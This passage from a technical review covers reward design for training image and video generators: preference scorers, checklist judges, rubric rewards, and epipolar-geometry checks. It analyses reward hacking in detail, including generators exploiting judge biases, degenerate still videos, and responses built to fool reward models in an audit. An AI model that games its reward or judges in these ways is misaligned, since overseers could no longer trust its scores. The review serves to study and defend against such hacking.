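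The adversarial reward did not remove all of PickScore's bias. The model trained with it beat the untrained model in 72.6% of comparisons of visual appeal, but its image quality was worse. Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a general image network distinct from the detector Grounding DINO. They added a small classifier trained to tell reference images from generated ones. This version improved on the untrained model in appeal, quality and fit to the prompt.

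The DINOv2 version is also a direct example of poor extrapolation. Its PickScore was 21.90, 0.92 lower than that of the model trained in the ordinary way on PickScore. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap implies that people will choose the PickScore-trained model's image about 72% of the time, but when people compared image quality, they chose the DINOv2 version's image 93.5% of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable because PickScore predicts overall choice, not just quality, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to the wording of the question.

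These experiments partly or wholly replace predicted votes with resemblance to Qwen-Image's output as the target. Mao and colleagues also tried anime or science-fiction pictures as references, and the generator adopted those styles. The reward therefore depends on someone choosing references that people like, and it probably penalises good images that look different from those references.

Mao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and obtained a PickScore of 21.84, barely above the starting value, whereas Liu and colleagues had kept nearly all of the gain with it. The experiments used different base models, and the penalty can look ineffective if it is too strong or the run is too short. It is therefore unclear whether the adversarial method is better than a well-tuned penalty.

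### Newer votes and combined scorers

Collecting votes on newer images also reduces extrapolation. *HPSv3* (2025) added images from generators such as FLUX.1-dev, along with high-quality photographs, because the HPSv2 data lacked both. *HPSv3++* (2026) trains its scorer to handle the shift in images that reinforcement learning causes. The scorer predicts 86.7% of the choices in HPSv3's dataset, 9.8 percentage points more than HPSv3 itself.

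Higher accuracy on recorded votes does not by itself prevent reward hacking. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes a newer scorer that reached 77.6% on the same dataset. In training runs, visible faults appeared around step 1,020 both with this scorer and with another one. Faces and objects became rigid and turned to face the viewer, invented details accumulated, and the images followed their prompts less closely. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example of training on HPSv3 that produced an attractive, high-scoring image that violated specific requirements of the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a scorer trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, but still adds separate terms for prompt content and reward hacking.

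Combining scorers helps when one of them penalises the faults that another rewards. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 raised Wang and colleagues' GenEval score from 59.31 to 64.85 and reduced the oversaturation without eliminating it. Adding CLIP to Pref-GRPO raised GenEval from 70.53 to 71.26, but PickScore fell from 23.02 to 22.86. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, HPSv2 still dominated after they added the detector, so the colours stayed too strong. The combination did not remove malformed objects because neither reward reliably detected them.

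When scorers are combined, their weights also matter. Mao and colleagues trained one model on PickScore and text recognition together. Its text accuracy reached 0.91, the same as with text recognition alone, but its PickScore was 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's 21.70. *Follow-Your-Preference++* got better results from an ensemble of scorers that labelled image pairs for training. The ensemble ranked first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations by public scorers with one inpainting model, and in 7 of 12 with another. GPT-4 placed it first or second in three of four evaluations for each model. The public scorers may share the ensemble's biases, so GPT-4's rankings are more informative, though GPT-4 is also a learned judge.

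## Judges that answer a checklist

A checklist reward splits the request into separate items. A judge answers a question about each item, and a formula combines the answers into one score. The separate answers show which requirements an image meets, unlike a preference scorer's single number. Because the judge is a general-purpose language or vision-language model, the items can cover materials, actions, artistic styles or medical advice, which GenEval's detector and the pixel program cannot check.

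Seven questions cover the GenEval 2 prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows": whether there are bicycles, whether there are four, whether they are white, whether they stand in front of the cows, and three more about the cows. A checklist for a written answer about chest pain might include "tells the reader when to call an ambulance" and "names the main warning signs". The judge can answer each item with yes or no, or a program can use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" as the item's score.

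### How the combination changes the reward

Suppose a judge scores five items 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root. A stricter rule gives 1 if every item scores at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The table also shows what happens if the generator raises one item's score by 0.1.

| Rule | Original scores | Failed item rises to 0.2 | One good item rises to 1.0 |
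|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| All items must pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a generator gains as much from improving its score on an item it already satisfies as from the same improvement on the one it fails. Under the geometric mean, that improvement raises the reward about seven times as much on the failed item. The strict rule matches what the user wants, but improving the failed item earns no reward until its score crosses the threshold.

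The choice matters because image generators satisfy most individual requirements but few whole prompts. Kamath and colleagues had people mark which requirements each image met. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied 84.4% of the individual requirements, so an arithmetic mean would give it a high score, but only 31.0% of its images satisfied all of them.

The geometric mean is also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If all five items deserve 0.9 and the judge wrongly gives one of them 0.1, the geometric mean falls from 0.9 to 0.58, while the arithmetic mean falls only to 0.74.

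### What splitting the request improves

A checklist reward can fail because the checklist omits something that matters, the judge misreads an item, or the generator learns to produce whatever this particular judge accepts. Splitting the request into short questions mainly reduces misreading. It doesn't add missing items, and the generator can still exploit a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

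*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on misreading. The researchers tested the same judges on the same images with whole and split questions, using prompts that include negated requests such as "a non-wooden bench". Three people labelled each of 600 images, and the researchers compared eight judges with the majority label. The table gives Cohen's kappa for four of the judges, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement.

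| Judge | One question for the whole prompt | One question per item | Per item, with negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |

All eight judges agreed better with people when they answered one question per item. Splitting the questions this way added 21.5 points to the agreement of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and moving to the 32-billion-parameter version added a further 4.6 points.

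Negative wording reduced the gain. The middle column shows results for "is the bench wooden?" (correct answer: no), and the last column for "is the bench non-wooden?" (correct answer: yes). Every judge did worse on the second form, by 1.3 to 18.8 points. A checklist writer can avoid this drop by phrasing each item positively and recording "no" as the expected answer. The checklist also needs an item asking whether there is a bench, because an image without one would also pass the "wooden" check.

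A pipeline of detectors and depth estimation scored 72.0 on the same images, and question wording does not affect it. Only one judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored higher. The comparison slightly favours the pipeline, because Elfatairy and colleagues fitted its thresholds on 140 of the 600 images. Even Qwen3-VL-32B was far from reliable, as about 16% of the images it passed were wrong.

### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built a checklist score called Soft-TIFA for GenEval 2. It improves on TIFA, an older method in which a language model writes the questions and may miss part of a long prompt. GenEval 2 creates its prompts from templates, and the same templates produce the questions, so every requirement has one. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B then answers. If P_i is the probability it gives to the expected answer for item i, and there are N items, the two versions of the score are

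Soft-TIFA_AM = (P_1 + … + P_N) / N

Soft-TIFA_GM = (P_1 × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic version estimates the share of requirements met, and the geometric version is meant to reflect whether the image satisfies the whole prompt. The researchers compared scores with human labels using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The geometric version reached 94.5% and the arithmetic version 93.0%. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% and TIFA reached 91.6%, both with the same judge.

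These differences are small, and the test is easier than providing a reward for GRPO, which compares images that one generator made for one prompt. The test pools images from eight generators and prompts with three to ten requirements, so many wrong images come from weak generators or very hard prompts.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a Soft-TIFA score matches the percentage of images that people accept. The geometric version averaged 44.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but people accepted 31.0% of its images. This gap can arise even without false passes, because the geometric mean gives partial credit. An image with six items at 0.9 and one at 0.1 scores 0.66, whereas a person would mark the whole image wrong.

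Splitting a prompt into short questions seems to help keep a judge reliable on newer images, which had undermined the original GenEval detector. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore and Soft-TIFA with three judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. Agreement with people dropped for generators released after the judge, but it dropped less with Soft-TIFA than with VQAScore, possibly because a short question about one object depends less on the look of the whole image. The researchers caution that the same drift may still appear over a longer period.

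### How often strong judges misread an item

Larger commercial judges also make many errors on single items. In *UniGenBench++*, an expanded version of the benchmark used to test Pref-GRPO, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 cases, each with an image, its prompt and one requirement. Five annotators decided whether the image met the requirement, and their majority decision counted as the correct answer.

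| Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa (0 to 1) | Unmet requirements passed | Met requirements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator against the other four | 94.8% | 0.78 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 68 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 73 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 128 | 160 |

The agreement figures make the judges look better than they are, because most requirements were met. According to the scores for the ten generators in the sample, people accepted 992 of the 1,200 cases, so a judge that accepted every case would have agreed with them 82.7% of the time. Gemini rejected only about 10% of the met requirements but passed 73 of the 208 unmet ones, or 35%. GPT-5.6 passed 33% of the unmet ones.

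Gupta and Joshi's formula would leave about 55% of the learning signal if such errors were random, but they have a pattern. Requirements that combined several conditions, or involved spatial relations and actions, accounted for 53% of Gemini's disagreements with people. Its accuracy ranged from 90% on style to 80% on logical reasoning, where people also agreed with one another least. A generator could therefore learn that approximate relations often pass.

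A judge can rank generators well and still be a poor reward. Gemini and the annotators ranked the ten generators in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 0.90 even though it marked 62% of the unmet requirements as met. Averaging over many prompts hides errors that affect all generators alike, whereas training uses each image's score.

Wang and colleagues also had three people check the checklist items. At least two of them judged 99.1% of 4,830 items to be grounded in the prompt, answerable from an image and clearly worded. This is good evidence that the checklists contain few bad items, but the audit did not check whether any items were missing.

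### Items that miss the connection between objects

A checklist can omit a necessary check even when it mentions everything in the prompt. Suppose a user supplies photographs of a person and a dog and asks for a picture of this person holding this dog. Three items might check that the person is present, that the dog is present and that someone is holding a dog. An image in which the person holds a different dog, while the dog from the photograph stands nearby, passes all three.

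*Visual Jev Rewards* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore included the identities in the question about the action, so "yes" is correct only if the right person holds the right dog. It fine-tuned a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,477 labelled questions of this kind and used the judge's average probability of "yes" as a GRPO reward. For comparison, it trained the same generator on two overall grades from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, one for following the instructions and one for keeping the subjects recognisable.

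On 897 selected test tasks, the checklist reward raised a composite score from 41.78 to 52.50, and the overall-grade reward raised it to 51.84. With one training run for each reward, the 0.66-point gap is too small to show that either is better. GPT-5.4 wrote the checklist questions, supplied the first round of training labels and produced the composite score, so the score could be biased towards the checklist reward.

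A comparison with human rankings was also inconclusive. The checklist score agreed with people on 63.5% of 126 image pairs and the overall grades on 60.3%, with a 95% interval for the difference from −8.3 to 16.7 percentage points. The image that the checklist ranked first had a severe identity error in 47.6% of tasks, compared with 45.2% for the overall grades. These errors were common even though the small judge's balanced accuracy on single questions, the average of its accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases, was 95.2%. One likely reason is that the checklist score is an arithmetic mean, so several correct minor items can outweigh a severe identity error such as the wrong dog.

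### Adding votes, limits on additions and a veto

In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combined checklists with the preference scorer trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where people compare the outputs of two unnamed models. The researchers trained FLUX.2-dev on 10,000 prompts from Arena users with four kinds of signal.

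The preference scorer measures general appeal. A checklist, averaging 18.2 questions per prompt, is used to check whether the image contains what the prompt requested. The questions form a tree, so if the image has no horse, the program marks the question about the horse's colour as failed without consulting the judge. A second checklist covers unwanted additions. One standard question is whether the image is free of "prominent objects, scenery, or decorative details" that the user did not request. A language model writes both checklists before training, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them during training.

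The second checklist applies only to prompts that a classifier labels "strict" because they leave little freedom. If a prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, roadside flowers are a reasonable choice, and penalising them would make the pictures barren. About 31% of the training prompts were strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts by hand and agreed with the classifier 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

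The researchers derived the fourth signal from 205 failures they examined after a first round of training. The generator had repeatedly added garbled writing to pictures that needed none and turned storybook illustrations into near-photographs. They wrote questions to detect both problems. For the second, the judge compares the image with one that the untrained generator made from the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from a single image whether the style has become too photographic.

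The detectors act as a veto. Let z_pref, z_content and z_additions be the three scores after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If a detector finds a problem, v is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The total reward is

R = z_pref − v × max(z_pref, 0) + z_content + g × z_additions

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. An image with garbled writing and a preference score of 1.5 gets 0 for preference. If its preference score is −0.5, it keeps −0.5. Clean images receive no bonus, so the generator cannot earn reward simply by satisfying the detectors.

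The researchers compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often two judges preferred the trained model's image.

| Training signals | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference scorer only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus unwanted additions on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
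| The same, plus unwanted additions on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| All signals, detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| All signals, detectors as a bonus | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Average of two models, trained with and without the veto | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The second row shows the effect of leaving qualities off the checklist. A generator trained only on requested content lost to its untrained version almost two times out of three, because no item covered detail or general appeal. Adding the preference scorer fixed much of this, but the combination still rewarded clutter. One prompt described children's toys appearing only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator trained on both also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The researchers suggest that such extra objects make the requested idea easier for the judge to recognise, which would mean the generator was learning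 what the judge accepts.

The veto clearly works better than a bonus, but adding it did not raise the win rate above that of the model without detectors. The two models failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights gave the best result. The veto model's wins came more often from clean lettering and following the prompt, while the other model's came more often from composition.

Gemini's figures are probably somewhat high, since the researchers used its verdicts on the same 1,000 prompts to pick the best of five versions from each run. When PickScore replaced the Arena scorer, restricting the list of unwanted additions to strict prompts still raised the win rate from 52.0% to 58.1%, but preference and requested content alone had already reached 57.7%. Each run used a single random seed, and no one checked the content questions by hand.

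Votes from Arena users provide evidence that does not depend on a judge. The final FLUX.2-dev model scored 1,202 on the leaderboard and the original scored 1,133, each with a margin of about 13 or 14 points. A 69-point gap means people should prefer the new model about 60% of the time. The model scored 1,190 before the averaging step, so averaging added 12 points, which is less than the margin of error. The preference scorer was trained on earlier votes from the same site, so this is a good test of whether the model pleases Arena users but a weaker test of whether it would please other people.

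### A critic's taste in lighting

An ordinary checklist has no item for mild changes of style, so a generator can drift in style without losing any reward. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) measures one source of such drift. It studies a method in which a vision-language model, called the critic, finds an error in an image and writes an improved prompt. The generator then learns to produce from the user's prompt what it would have produced from the improved one.

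When a request for four brown monkeys produced only three, the critic corrected the number but also added a mossy log and sunset light. Without any special instruction, the critic added settings or lighting in 59% to 74% of its rewrites. To trace the effect, the researchers told the critic to put warm sunset light into every rewrite. The share of sunset images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 2.2% to 82.1%. Across three generators and two versions of the method, the final share ranged from 82.1% to 99.6%.

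Soft-TIFA doesn't penalise unrequested lighting, because its questions cover only the objects, attributes and relations in the prompt. The score still fell sometimes, when the new style interfered with the requested content. But when the critic favoured cold light or old film, some versions of another generator, FLUX.2-klein, scored higher than before training, even though nearly every image had taken on the critic's style.

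The fix was to write the critic's version twice, once with the correct number of monkeys and once with the number shown, and train only on the difference between the two. The log and the sunset appear in both versions, so they mostly cancel out. The share of images with a sunset stayed between 1.2% and 2.4%, close to the rate before training.

The researchers also rescored the outputs with InternVL3.5-38B, because the critic and Soft-TIFA's usual judge were both Qwen3-VL models and might make the same errors. Qwen-Image's score rose from 33.9 to 45.3 with the usual judge and from 50.4 to 59.2 with InternVL3.5-38B, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting one model family's mistakes. InternVL3.5-38B used the same kind of checklist, so its score could not reveal the sunsets. Detecting them required a separate question about each image's style.

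These habits entered through the rewritten prompts. A judge that only returns yes or no can't transfer stylistic preferences this directly. In the same study, a reward equal to the share of satisfied checklist items left the score almost unchanged, at 33.3, but that run used only one image per prompt, too few for a method that learns by comparing images within a group.

### Checklists for written answers

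For text, checklists have outperformed a judge that gives one overall grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a checklist of 7 to 20 items, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged 16 responses to each question.

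The researchers tried two ways of combining the items. In the explicit version, the judge decides each item separately and a program computes

r = (w_1c_1 + … + w_kc_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

where c_j is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 otherwise. The weights w_j are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With one item of each kind, a response that misses only the essential item still earns 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66.

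In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the response one grade from 1 to 10. This version did best, with relative improvements over a judge giving one overall grade without a checklist of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading lists written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

The strongest result for checklists came from a reward that doesn't add up separate verdicts. The list seems to help mainly by specifying what the judge should check. Gunjal and colleagues found the same in a test without training, where judges picked the better of two medical answers. Including the checklist improved every judge, and small ones the most. The drawback of the implicit version is that no one can see which item lowered a grade.

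A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the list from that of the reference answer.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| Checklist written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A checklist written without a reference answer helped about as much as showing the judge a correct answer. Using the reference to write the checklist added another 3.9 points, presumably because the writer then left out fewer important facts. A fixed list of general items, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than lists written for each question.

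The 31% gain on HealthBench should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the test, so a model that had learned the grader's weaknesses would also score well on the test. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence of real improvement because that test has an answer key, although it measures only whether the final choice is right.

### Sending items to a program

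Some items on a checklist have an exact answer even when the whole task does not. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checklist methods, argues that checklist rewards complement verifiable ones, because a check on the final answer does not measure the quality of the reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two in a method, RLR3, and used it to train a vision-language model that answers questions about images in writing.

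RLR3 scores each item in one of two ways. If the item has a definite value, such as a time, a number or the position of an object, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. About 61% of the items in the reward-model data were of this kind. For the rest, a judge compares the response with a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

The researchers also limited what the language model sees. The extractor is not given the target value, because it might copy it instead of reading the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because either could work out the answer from it and credit a response that never stated that answer. The program must check an actual value. If the extractor could reduce "the man in the red hat is left of the bicycle" to "true", the program's comparison would be exact, but a language model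 would still have decided whether the claim was correct.

The combination rule prevents minor items from making up for a major failure. The reward is 0 if the response fails any essential item, or if it only partly satisfies two or more. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of all the items. The response that earned 0.66 despite missing the essential medical item would earn 0 under this rule.

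The untrained model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. The researchers trained it on three datasets, comparing RLR3 with ordinary checks of the final answer. The ordinary checks raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and RLR3 raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Most of the benchmarks have known answers, so the gains don't depend on the judge used in training. The gains are modest, however, and the researchers chose the best version from each run by its average on these same benchmarks.

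Yu and colleagues also constructed 1,000 bad responses to test how easily they could pass, including some that never gave a final answer and some designed to fool the reward model. The table shows the share that wrongly received credit.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False passes, no final answer | False passes, designed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the program's comparison | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
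| Model also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Model also sees the target value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

The four set-ups are nearly equally accurate on ordinary responses, but they differ on responses that a model might learn to produce during training. A developer who tested only ordinary responses would therefore see no reason to hide the target or add the program. The correct labels for ordinary responses came from the votes of several stronger models, not from people, so the 95% measures agreement with those models.

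Even with every safeguard in place, the deceptive responses received undeserved credit on nearly one in five items. The rate was 21.4% for items that a program checked and 13.7% for items left to the judge. The two groups contain different items, so the difference does not show that judges are safer. The rate for program-checked items does show that an exact comparison gives limited protection when a language model must first extract the value, because a response can mislead that model. The responses were written for the audit, and the researchers did not measure whether false passes became more common during training.

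## Two-view geometry as a check on video

When a camera moves through a room in which nothing else moves, any two frames satisfy an equation, whatever the room looks like. A program can use this equation to test whether the frames of a generated video are consistent, without a reference video or a judge. Generated videos often fail the test because walls bend as the camera passes, chairs change shape or the background drifts. Kupyn, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, used the equation to rank videos for training.

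### Why a point must lie on a line

Suppose one frame shows the corner of a window. The frame fixes the corner's direction from the camera but not its distance, so the corner could be anywhere along a ray that starts at the camera. In a frame taken from a second position, this ray appears as a straight line, called the epipolar line. The corner must appear on that line, and its distance determines where.

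A single 3×3 matrix F, the fundamental matrix, gives these lines for every point in a pair of frames. It depends on how the camera moved and on its lens, but not on the scene. Let x = (u, v, 1) stand for the point in column u and row v of the first frame, and x′ = (u′, v′, 1) for the matching point in the second. If both show the same point of a rigid scene, then

x′ᵀ F x = 0

where ᵀ means that x′ is written as a row, so that the product is a single number. The simplest case is a camera that slides to the right without turning. Its matrix has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0), and the equation reduces to v − v′ = 0. Near objects shift further than distant ones, but every point has to stay in its row.

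In practice the left side is rarely exactly zero. What remains is the residual, the amount by which the measured points violate the equation. It has no natural unit, because multiplying F by any number leaves the equation unchanged. The Sampson error, which dates from 1982, converts the residual into an approximate squared distance in pixels:

S = (x′ᵀ F x)² / (a_1² + a_2² + b_1² + b_2²)

Here a = F x and b = Fᵀ x′, and the subscripts refer to their first two components. For the sliding camera, the denominator is 2, so if the window corner appears 4 pixels below its row, S is 16/2 = 8. This is the smallest total squared correction that would restore the equation, since moving the point 2 pixels in each frame gives 2² + 2² = 8.

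### From matched points to training pairs

The camera positions in a generated video are unknown, so Kupyn and colleagues estimate F from the frames. They use SIFT, a hand-written method from 1999, to find distinctive spots and match those that look alike in two frames. Eight matches are enough to compute F. RANSAC repeats the computation with many random sets of matches and keeps the matrix that fits the most matches, so a few wrong ones have little effect. The video's score is the average Sampson error. Like the pixel program for coloured shapes, this measurement step contains no trained network.

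The error also depends on the scene, so the researchers compared only videos made from the same prompt. They generated three videos for each of 24,000 prompts using Wan2.1, an open 1.3-billion-parameter video generator. The prompts describe static scenes filmed by a moving camera. After discarding nearly motionless videos and pairs with similar errors, they used DPO to train the generator to prefer the lower-error video in each remaining pair.

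The ranking is fairly stable. Shifting the matched points at random by 20 pixels left 98% of the rankings unchanged, and a shift of 60 pixels left 60% unchanged, not far above the 50% expected by chance. This stability does not show that the video with the lower error is more consistent. A comparison with real footage is more informative. Real videos of static scenes had a median error of 5.2, compared with 7.4 for the preferred generated videos and 18.9 for the rejected ones. (These medians are on a different scale from the averages below.) Even real footage has some error, presumably because the matching is imprecise.

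### What a zero error leaves open

The program fits the fundamental matrix F to the same frames that it then checks. Because F has seven free parameters, some matrix fits almost any seven point matches exactly, even random ones, and only additional matches can reveal an error. The program also tests only whether some camera movement explains the frames. If the prompt asks for a slow circle around a statue and the camera lurches sideways, the error can still be zero.

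The check also can't detect errors in how far a point moves along its epipolar line. With the sliding camera, the window corner has zero error whether it moves 20 pixels along its row or 80. For two frames this is reasonable, since each shift corresponds to some distance from the camera. Over a longer video, however, the corner could seem two metres away in one pair of frames and five metres away in the next, and a wall that ripples sideways would pass in every pair.

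Moving objects can give a correct video a high error. For example, the points on a car crossing the street usually leave their epipolar lines. This is why Kupyn and colleagues trained only on prompts for static scenes. They also report that repetitive textures, blur and a lack of distinctive features can cause both false passes and false rejections. An object that vanishes between two frames has no match in the second, so it adds no error.

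A motionless video is a degenerate solution. If the two frames are identical, x′ equals x for every point, and the sliding camera's matrix gives v − v = 0 everywhere. A slow pan across a flat photograph also satisfies the equation exactly, because a suitable F exists for any two views of a flat surface. A rule against motionless videos would not prevent such a pan, which has movement but no depth. Kupyn and colleagues do not report that their model learned to produce one.

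### The price of keeping videos in motion

To discourage still videos, the researchers subtracted from the training loss a term, weighted by λ, that grows with the variation between frames. They measured movement by the dynamic degree, a benchmark score based on how far pixels move between frames. Motion quality in the table is the share of comparisons in which VideoReward, a preference scorer for video, scored the trained model's video above the untrained model's.

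| Weight λ | Dynamic degree | Motion quality | Sampson error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.751 | – | 0.190 |
| 0 | 0.627 | 71.5% | 0.127 |
| 0.00001 | 0.629 | 70.0% | 0.130 |
| 0.001 (chosen) | 0.710 | 69.5% | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 0.860 | 23.5% | 0.192 |

Without the extra term, the model moved towards the degenerate solution of still video but stayed far from it. The chosen weight recovered about two thirds of the lost movement with little loss in the other two columns. With the largest weight, the videos moved more than the untrained model's, but their motion was much worse and the gain in geometric consistency disappeared. The term rewards any change over time, including flicker and jerky camera movement.

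### Evidence from outside the reward

Training lowered the Sampson error by 31%, from 0.190 to 0.131. Because the training pairs were chosen using the same error, this shows only that the training worked as intended. The best independent evidence comes from people, who judged visible artefacts and the stability of the motion without using the equation. They rated 71.8% of the trained model's videos as geometrically consistent, compared with 54.1% of the untrained model's.

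Annotators also compared the two models' videos directly, preferring the trained model's motion 53.2% of the time and the untrained model's 18.5%. When the untrained model's video was inconsistent, those figures were 60.4% and 7.5%. Part of that wider margin would probably appear even without training, because a second attempt is often better when the first went wrong.

A third test built a three-dimensional model of each scene from 80% of the frames and used it to predict the remaining 20%. After training, the predictions were more accurate on all three measures. PSNR, for example, rose from 22.32 to 23.13 decibels, which corresponds to about 17% less squared error. This test checks more than the reward does because a single model has to fit all the frames, so points can't slide freely along their lines. But it also assumes a static scene, and it's easier to pass if the camera moves less.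 The frames resembled the first frame slightly less after training than before, so they had not simply become copies of one another. Scores from a separate network that rates the realism of perspective barely changed (0.426 before, 0.428 after).

More data of the same kind does not explain the improvement. Kupyn and colleagues fine-tuned the same generator on real videos of static scenes, which should satisfy the equation closely. On a general set of prompts, the resulting model's videos scored higher on VideoReward than the untrained model's 44.75% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the model trained on ranked pairs. Training on ranked pairs helped less when the generator started from a given image, where the error fell from 0.215 to 0.197 and PSNR dropped slightly.

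A low Sampson error can be misleading, most clearly with DRO, another training method, which does not use the starting model as a reference. DRO reduced the error to 0.068, about half of what DPO reached in the same comparison, but its videos had strong artefacts. VideoReward still preferred them to the untrained model's videos 64.5% of the time, so neither score reflected the artefacts.

### How the choice of matcher changes the reward

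The equation stays the same whichever method finds the matching points, but the method affects which videos rank higher. Kupyn and colleagues tried two trained networks in place of SIFT. With one of them, SEA-RAFT, which estimates the movement of every pixel, the ranking favoured oversaturated scenes. The resulting model won 80.3% of VideoReward's visual quality comparisons, the highest share for any matcher. As with HPSv2 on still images, a learned scorer gave high marks to colours that the researchers regarded as reward hacking.

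LightGlue, like SIFT, matches distinctive points, but in videos with artefacts its matches were in the clean areas. A video with a melting sofa in front of a sharp brick wall could get a low error because nearly all the matches would lie on the wall. The reward needs matches across the whole frame, including the damaged parts. The researchers saw no comparable reward hacking with SIFT.

They also compared their reward with learned measures of video quality and concluded that classical geometry gives cleaner training signals. The evidence for this is weaker than their text suggests. They report an error of 0.131 for their method, against 0.179 for a model trained on VideoReward's motion score and 0.176 for one trained on MEt3R, a learned measure of consistency between views. In the accompanying table, however, the error for their method is 0.170. The 0.131 comes from the full training run,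 while the comparisons used only a subset of the data, which probably explains the higher figure. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 0.170 against 0.176 and 0.179. Even this small lead is on the measure their method was trained on, and the models trained on MEt3R and on the Sampson error had the same MEt3R score.

### Rewards from a learned reconstruction

Given the distance to a point, a program can predict the point's exact position in the next frame and so detect whether it has slid along its line. *VIGOR* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) obtains these distances from VGGT, a network that estimates the camera positions and the depth of every pixel from a set of frames. The program selects the 20% of small patches that receive the most attention in VGGT's early layers, which tends to leave out areas such as sky. A tracker follows the centre of each patch through the video. The program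 also places each point in three-dimensional space, projects it into the other frames and averages the gap between the predicted and tracked positions.

If the estimated depth implies that the window corner should move 20 pixels and the tracker measures 80, the error is 60 pixels, whereas under the epipolar equation it would be zero. A motionless video still scores perfectly, so Yin and colleagues add a penalty on stillness and a second term that discourages jerky changes.

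However, VGGT may hide the faults that the reward should detect. In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found that the network does use geometric relations. They could read out the fundamental matrix from its middle layers onwards, although nobody had trained VGGT to compute it, and disabling the parts that match points between views ruined its geometry. But when they covered patches in one of two images, about half of the attention heads that had matched those patches still pointed to the correct hidden location, because the network had filled in the missing part using patterns learned in training.

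This robustness is mostly useful for reconstructing a real room. In a reward, it could let faulty videos pass because VGGT may repair the fault, much as text recognisers restore a malformed letter. The experiment used covered patches on computer-rendered objects, so how often VGGT repairs faults in generated videos is still unknown. Kupyn and colleagues directly compared training on a VGGT-based error with training on the Sampson error on static scenes, and found little difference. The VGGT-based error gave a Sampson error of 0.105, and training on the Sampson error itself gave 0.098. VideoReward's ratings differed by half a percentage point.

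### Scenes with moving objects

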